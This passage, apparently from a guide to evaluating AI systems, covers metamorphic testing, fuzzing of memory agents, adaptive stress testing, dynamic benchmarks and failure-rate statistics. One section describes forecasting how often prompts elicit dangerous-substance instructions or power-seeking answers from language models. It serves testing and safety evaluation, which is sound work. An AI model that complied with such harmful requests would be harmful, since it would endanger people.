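A test can start from any suitable input, such as a message in a product's logs. A program changes the input, runs the system on both versions and flags the pair if the outputs break the expected relation. In an example from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), GPT-4 had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" for one wording and "entailment" for a paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong.

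The researchers collected 191 relations from earlier work, turned 36 of them into programs and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the models broke the relation in 18% of tests. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which describes the same study, reports that this rate reached 80% for some relations. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Cho and colleagues checked 937 of the flagged pairs by hand and found that only about 60% showed a real fault. If those pairs were typical, real faults occurred in about 11% of tests. False alarms are hard to avoid because automatic rewording can change a sentence's meaning. A program that swaps synonyms might turn "a cheap hotel" into "a shoddy hotel", and a model that then reports a more negative tone is correct.

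Metamorphic tests also miss consistent errors. A model that answers "neutral" to everything passes every test that requires the same answer for two inputs. In the study, comparing answers with human labels found more faults, so metamorphic testing is most useful where labels are scarce.

### Fuzzing

A metamorphic test usually makes one change to an input. Fuzzing repeatedly changes inputs, runs the system on them, and keeps those that produce new behaviour for further changes. After many rounds, it can reach inputs that a single change would not.

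Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, used fuzzing on agents with persistent memory, which store facts from past conversations and retrieve them later. Their program, U-Fuzz, starts with a copy of an agent's memory and a question about it. It then works as follows:

1. Change either the question or the memory. For example, rephrase "Where does Emma live?", or add a record that Emma has moved.
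2. Check that the change is valid, without looking at how the agent responds to it.
3. Run the original and changed versions on separate copies of the memory.
4. Record a failure if the agent handles the change wrongly, for instance by ranking Emma's old address above the new one.
5. Keep the changed version for the next round if it retrieved a record that no earlier test had reached, or a new combination of records.

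The program outputs a list of distinct failures, each with the change that caused it. It doesn't use these failures to decide what to keep. The table gives the average number of distinct failures from three searches of 8,000 runs, using long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark. The last two columns show the share of memory records that the tests retrieved at least once.

| Memory system | Failures, random changes | Failures, guided by coverage only | Failures, U-Fuzz | Records reached, coverage only | Records reached, U-Fuzz |
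|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 | 27.7 | 45.3 | 59% | 62% |
| A-Mem | 21.7 | 31.3 | 73.3 | 54% | 55% |
| Graphiti | 18.7 | 30.3 | 62.0 | 47% | 46% |
| MemOS | 15.0 | 30.0 | 53.7 | 65% | 67% |

U-Fuzz found many more failures than the coverage-guided search, although both reached about the same share of records. Retrieving a record once shows little about whether the agent will use it correctly for other questions or after an update. On Mem0, changing only the questions exposed 33.0 failures, and changing only the memory exposed 27.0.

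A team can search for failures without seeing which records the agent retrieves. Meng and colleagues also guided U-Fuzz with only the final responses of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it still found more failures than random changes did. But without the retrieved records, a tester can't tell whether the agent picked the wrong record or misused the right one.

### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures develop over a series of events, such as a gust of wind followed by a late warning. A search in a simulator can nearly always find a series that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the system's lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Developers learn little from such a case, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure.

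The inputs are a simulator, a definition of failure and a model of how probable each disturbance is. At each step, a search program chooses a disturbance, and the simulator returns its probability and whether a failure has occurred. If the disturbances are independent, the probability of the whole path is

p(path) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T)

where x₁ to x_T are the disturbances. Suppose the sudden swerve has a probability of one in a million, while another crash needs three ordinary disturbances, each with a probability of 5%. The second path has a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000, so the search should prefer it. Programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying, which gives −13.8 for the swerve and −9.0 for the other path.

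Until a search finds its first failure, it needs something else to guide it. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes an objective that first rewards paths for getting closer to a failure, then rewards them for being probable once they reach one. For aircraft, the measure of closeness could be the distance between two planes.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near-collisions and reported the results to the system's developers. A variant of the method, useful after an update, runs the old and new systems side by side to find cases where only the new one fails.

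*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to language models that drive a simulated car. The search freezes a traffic scene and alters the prompt using nine possible actions: choosing a cautious or aggressive driving instruction, hiding any of four sensor readings, removing the worked examples, adding noise, or shuffling the details. Combining these actions gives 240 different prompts per scene. Collecting five answers to every prompt across 20 scenes would take 24,000 model calls, so the search explores only the most promising branches.

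One of its measures of trouble is the entropy of the five answers. Suppose a model chooses "stay in lane" all five times, but after the program hides the vehicle's speed, it chooses "stay in lane" three times and "accelerate" twice. Entropy rises from 0 to 0.67, or 42% of the maximum for five possible actions. The program receives this increase as its reward and continues from there.

The search found prompts that made small open models act inconsistently or crash. This version doesn't account for how likely each change is, so losing a reliable sensor counts the same as losing an unreliable one. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could add a penalty for unlikely changes. Inconsistent answers aren't always a fault, since a driver who can't see the speed has good reason to be unsure.

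### Collecting items wherever the current model fails

A team can use these searches, or people, to find new cases for its benchmark. In a dynamic benchmark, annotators look for cases that the current model gets wrong and add them to the data. Developers train a new model on the enlarged data, and the annotators then look for its errors.

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied how far this process can go. They assumed that the annotators find every kind of error, that a perfect model exists, and that each new model gets at most a fraction ε of its training mix wrong. The final system takes a majority vote of the models from all rounds.

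Suppose ε is 1% and the original data match real use. The first model is wrong on at most 1% of cases. In the next round, half the data are original cases and half are the first model's errors. The second model may get up to 1% of this mix wrong, so it can repeat at most 2% of the first model's errors. Both models are therefore wrong together on at most 1% × 2% = 0.02% of cases. The same reasoning gives 0.03% for the first and third models, and 0.06% for the second and third. A majority vote of the three fails only if at least two are wrong, so its error is at most the sum of these figures, 0.11%, compared with 1% for a single model.

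After that, more rounds may not help. The researchers proved that the error can stay at or above ε²/8, about 0.001% in this example, however many rounds are run. One reason is forgetting. Each new batch of errors makes the older batches a smaller share of the data, so after 100 equal batches, a model that gets 1% of the data wrong could fail an entire old batch.

This is a worst-case result, and 0.001% is much lower than 0.11%, so the proof doesn't rule out improvement in later rounds. The simulations are more informative about practice. Shirali and colleagues ran the process 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of images, and 50 times on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The error levelled off above zero, although zero error was possible. On CIFAR-10, runs that began badly stayed worse than the others. The models were small, and the researchers knew of no real dynamic benchmark that had lasted more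 than 20 rounds.

Wrong labels can make a dynamic benchmark worse over time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 two-choice items have the wrong label and a model correctly answers 99% of all the items. The model will appear to fail about 30 items, about 20 of them only because the label is wrong. If a team adds these 30 items to its benchmark without checking them, about two-thirds of the additions will be mislabelled. Researchers have proved that such items can come to make up a substantial share of the data.

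Items chosen because one model failed them also make comparisons with other models unfair. That model scores close to zero on them, while an equally good model with different weaknesses may get many right. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), prompts that an editing program had made harder for one model were similarly hard overall for others, but the models failed on different prompts. Scores from different rounds aren't comparable either, because the questions have changed. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) recommends keeping dated snapshots of a dynamic benchmark, which would let a team run old and new models on the same version.

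### What a clean result shows

Suppose a team runs n independent tests and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if a system passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests about one time in 20, so the team can't rule out that rate. If customers use the system 100,000 times a day, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 daily failures.

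| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The bound is an upper limit, and the actual failure rate may be much lower. The bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n if one test fails and 6.3 ÷ n if two fail.

Repeated runs of the same task don't count as independent tests of how the system handles new tasks. Ten runs of each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but if every run of a task tends to end the same way, they provide little more evidence than 30 single runs would. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3 ÷ n to 6 ÷ n.

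### The cost of a bound for every situation

A single bound applies to the average failure rate across all the situations tested. To show that the rate is below 1% in each situation, a team needs 300 tests without a failure in every cell of its coverage grid. The online shop's assistant described earlier had 24 combinations of request, language, point in the conversation and order lookup tool, so it would need 24 × 300 = 7,200 tests. The longer list of 72 combinations would need 21,600.

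Even then, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one of the 24 may well be wrong. For 95% confidence in all 24 at once, the team can divide the 5% by 24. The 3 in the formula then becomes −ln(0.05 ÷ 24) = 6.2, and the total rises to nearly 15,000 tests.

Bounds for pairs of values require fewer tests, because each test counts towards several pairs. If the team spreads 1,800 tests evenly over the 24 combinations, every pair gets at least 300. But like scores for pairs, these bounds can hide a fault that affects only one combination.

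Rare but harmful situations still need their own tests. If refund requests made while the lookup tool is down account for 1% of use, a random sample of 300 conversations will include about three of them. Even if the system handles all three correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in that situation is 63%.

### Failure types nobody has seen yet

When tests do reveal failures, a team may want to know whether it has found most of the types. The Good-Turing estimate uses the types that appeared exactly once:

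chance that the next run shows a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of runs

To see why, imagine removing one run at random from the results. Its failure type will be missing from the remaining runs only if no other run showed it. The chance of picking such a run is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the total number of runs. The estimate assumes that the next run will behave like the one removed.

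Here are invented results from 1,000 runs of an agent:

| Times a failure type appeared | Number of types | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 9 | 9 |
| Twice | 4 | 8 |
| 23 times | 1 | 23 |

The agent failed on 40 of 1,000 runs, or 4%. The chance that the next run shows a new type of failure is about 9 ÷ 1,000, or 0.9%. Nearly a quarter of future failures will therefore at first be of types the team hasn't seen (0.9% ÷ 4%). If all 40 failures had been of one type, the estimated chance of a new type would be zero.

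With only nine such types, the 95% margin is about 0.8 percentage points either way. An estimate of zero doesn't prove that no types remain, just as a clean test doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. The formula also doesn't estimate how many types are missing. A total probability of 0.9% could come from nine types that each occur once in 1,000 runs, or from 900 that each occur once in 100,000.

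The result depends on how the tester sorts failures. Someone who treats every wrong date as a separate type will count more types seen once than someone who groups them as "date errors". The team should set its grouping rules before it starts counting.

### Why searched failures are not a rate

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate apply only to the mix of cases from which a team draws its tests. They describe real use if the tests are a random sample of real use, but 300 clean results on mainly easy requests don't show how often the system fails on difficult ones.

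A search targets inputs that are likely to cause failures, so the share of its tests that fail depends on how intensive the search is. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, an editing program rewrote each prompt several times, and the later rounds produced over half of the total increase in severity. The paper therefore treats its results as a measure of vulnerability under pressure, not of how often hallucinations occur in use. Similarly, U-Fuzz's 45 failures in 8,000 runs don't mean that Mem0 fails 0.6% of the time in ordinary use.

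Testers can correct for an unusual mix if they know how likely each case was to enter the test:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum over failed tests of (probability in use ÷ probability in the test)

Suppose a team runs 500 tests with the lookup tool down and 500 with it working. The assistant fails 50 of the first group and one of the second, so the raw failure rate is 5.1%. In real use, the tool is down only 1% of the time, so each failure with the tool down gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and the failure with it working gets 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. The estimated failure rate in real use is (50 × 0.02 + 1.98) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.3%. Two thirds of that comes from a single failure, so the team needs more tests with the tool working.

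This correction fails if the test had no chance of including some cases that occur in use. It is also rarely possible after fuzzing, because each test depends on earlier results and nobody knows its probability. Some methods are designed from the start to allow the calculation. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that builds an approximate model of where a system fails, and uses it both to search for failures and to estimate their probability.

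A simpler approach is to use the search to find a type of situation the system handles badly, then measure separately how often that situation occurs and how often the system fails in it. If a fuzzer shows that an agent mishandles changes of address, the team can count how many real conversations include one and test the agent on a random sample of those. If they make up 0.5% of conversations and the agent fails on 30% of the sample, this fault affects about 0.15% of all conversations.

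Failure counts from real use should also be divided by the amount of use. Pan and colleagues compared four developers of automated vehicles and found that their ranking by total disengagements differed from their ranking by disengagements per mile. For agents, the amount of use could be measured in hours of work or tool calls. Pan and colleagues recommend testing representative conditions first, then the conditions in which failures are more likely or more serious.

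### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

The rule of three counts every passed test the same, but some passes are much closer to failure than others. For example, a language model may refuse a harmful request 99 times in 100 and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses differences in how close passes are to failure to predict problems that a small test is unlikely to show.

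They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the prompt. If they are interested in one exact answer, they can calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities. The forecast then has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a sample, for example 1,000 prompts.
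2. Take the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare they are, then extend the line to rarer prompts.

The straight line comes from a statistical result about the extreme values of large samples. In a simplified example with two measured points, −ln p falls by a third each time prompts become ten times rarer.

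| How rare the prompt is | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |

If the team samples one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, it will probably see no failures. But according to the forecast, the worst of 100,000 prompts may produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

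Low probabilities also add up. The chance of at least one failure over n prompts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

For 10,000 prompts that each have a probability of 0.01%, this is 63%, even though no single prompt is particularly dangerous.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. The method underestimated this probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

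With a tenfold margin of error, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one exact answer, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a revealing keyword. These forecasts were typically within a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

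Forecasts were also fairly accurate for multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power, with an average error of 5 percentage points in the highest probability. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in practice.

The main weakness is the assumption that future prompts will resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model, and that users may find new uses for it. The line depends on only ten prompts, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. The evidence for the method covers only models from 2024 and forecasts up to about a thousand times the sample size, while a popular service may answer billions of prompts. The method is a useful addition to a clean test result, but it can't replace monitoring after release.

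### Using the failures a search has found

Fixing the exact inputs that failed is rarely enough. *ProbeLLM* (2026) distinguishes a failure case, one input the model gets wrong, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern with a common cause. Developers should try to fix the failure mode. The cause may be outside the model, and U-Fuzz can help locate it. If the agent never retrieved Emma's new address, the fault is in how it selects records, but if it retrieved the address and still gave the old one, the fault is in a later step.

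To check that a suspected pattern is real, testers can keep what seems to cause the failure and change everything else. *ProbeAgent* (2026) does this automatically. In one of its examples, the failures all involve an agent working out a result but not delivering it, and the program tests for this fault with new tasks in other contexts. If the agent fails only on the original task, the supposed cause is probably wrong.

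A pattern can also be an accident of which cases a search found. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) used 40 customer-service tasks to look for rules describing where agents fail, and reserved another 40 to confirm them. Neither of the two models tested gave a rule that met the required stability score of 0.60. The best scores were 0.37 and 0.27. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed a real pattern, but it could just as easily have mistaken a chance pattern for a rule.

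Training on the failures also risks teaching the model those cases instead of the general skill. Shirali and colleagues cite two studies that found that training on examples collected to fool a model doesn't necessarily make it more accurate or robust. A team should therefore give its developers only some of the failures of each type and hold out the rest. It should keep close variants of a failure in the same group, or the held-out cases will be near-copies of the training cases. It also needs someone who hasn't seen the fix to write new forms of the fault.

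The table shows invented results for a fix that didn't work well. Both versions run afresh, because some failures don't recur.

| Test cases | Old version, run again | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the developers used | 6 of 40 passed | 38 of 40 passed |
| Held-out failures of the same type | 4 of 20 passed | 6 of 20 passed |
| New forms of the same fault | 12 of 50 passed | 15 of 50 passed |
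| Random sample of ordinary use | 960 of 1,000 passed | 945 of 1,000 passed |

The new version passes almost all the cases its developers used, but it does little better than the old version on the held-out failures and the new forms, and chance could explain those gains. It has overfitted to the developers' cases. It may also have become slightly worse at ordinary requests.

The rule of three also doesn't apply to a rerun of tests that led to a fix. If one of 300 random tests fails and the developers fix the fault, a clean rerun doesn't give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, because those tests have become validation data. That bound requires 300 new tests with no failures, drawn at random from real use after the fix is finished.
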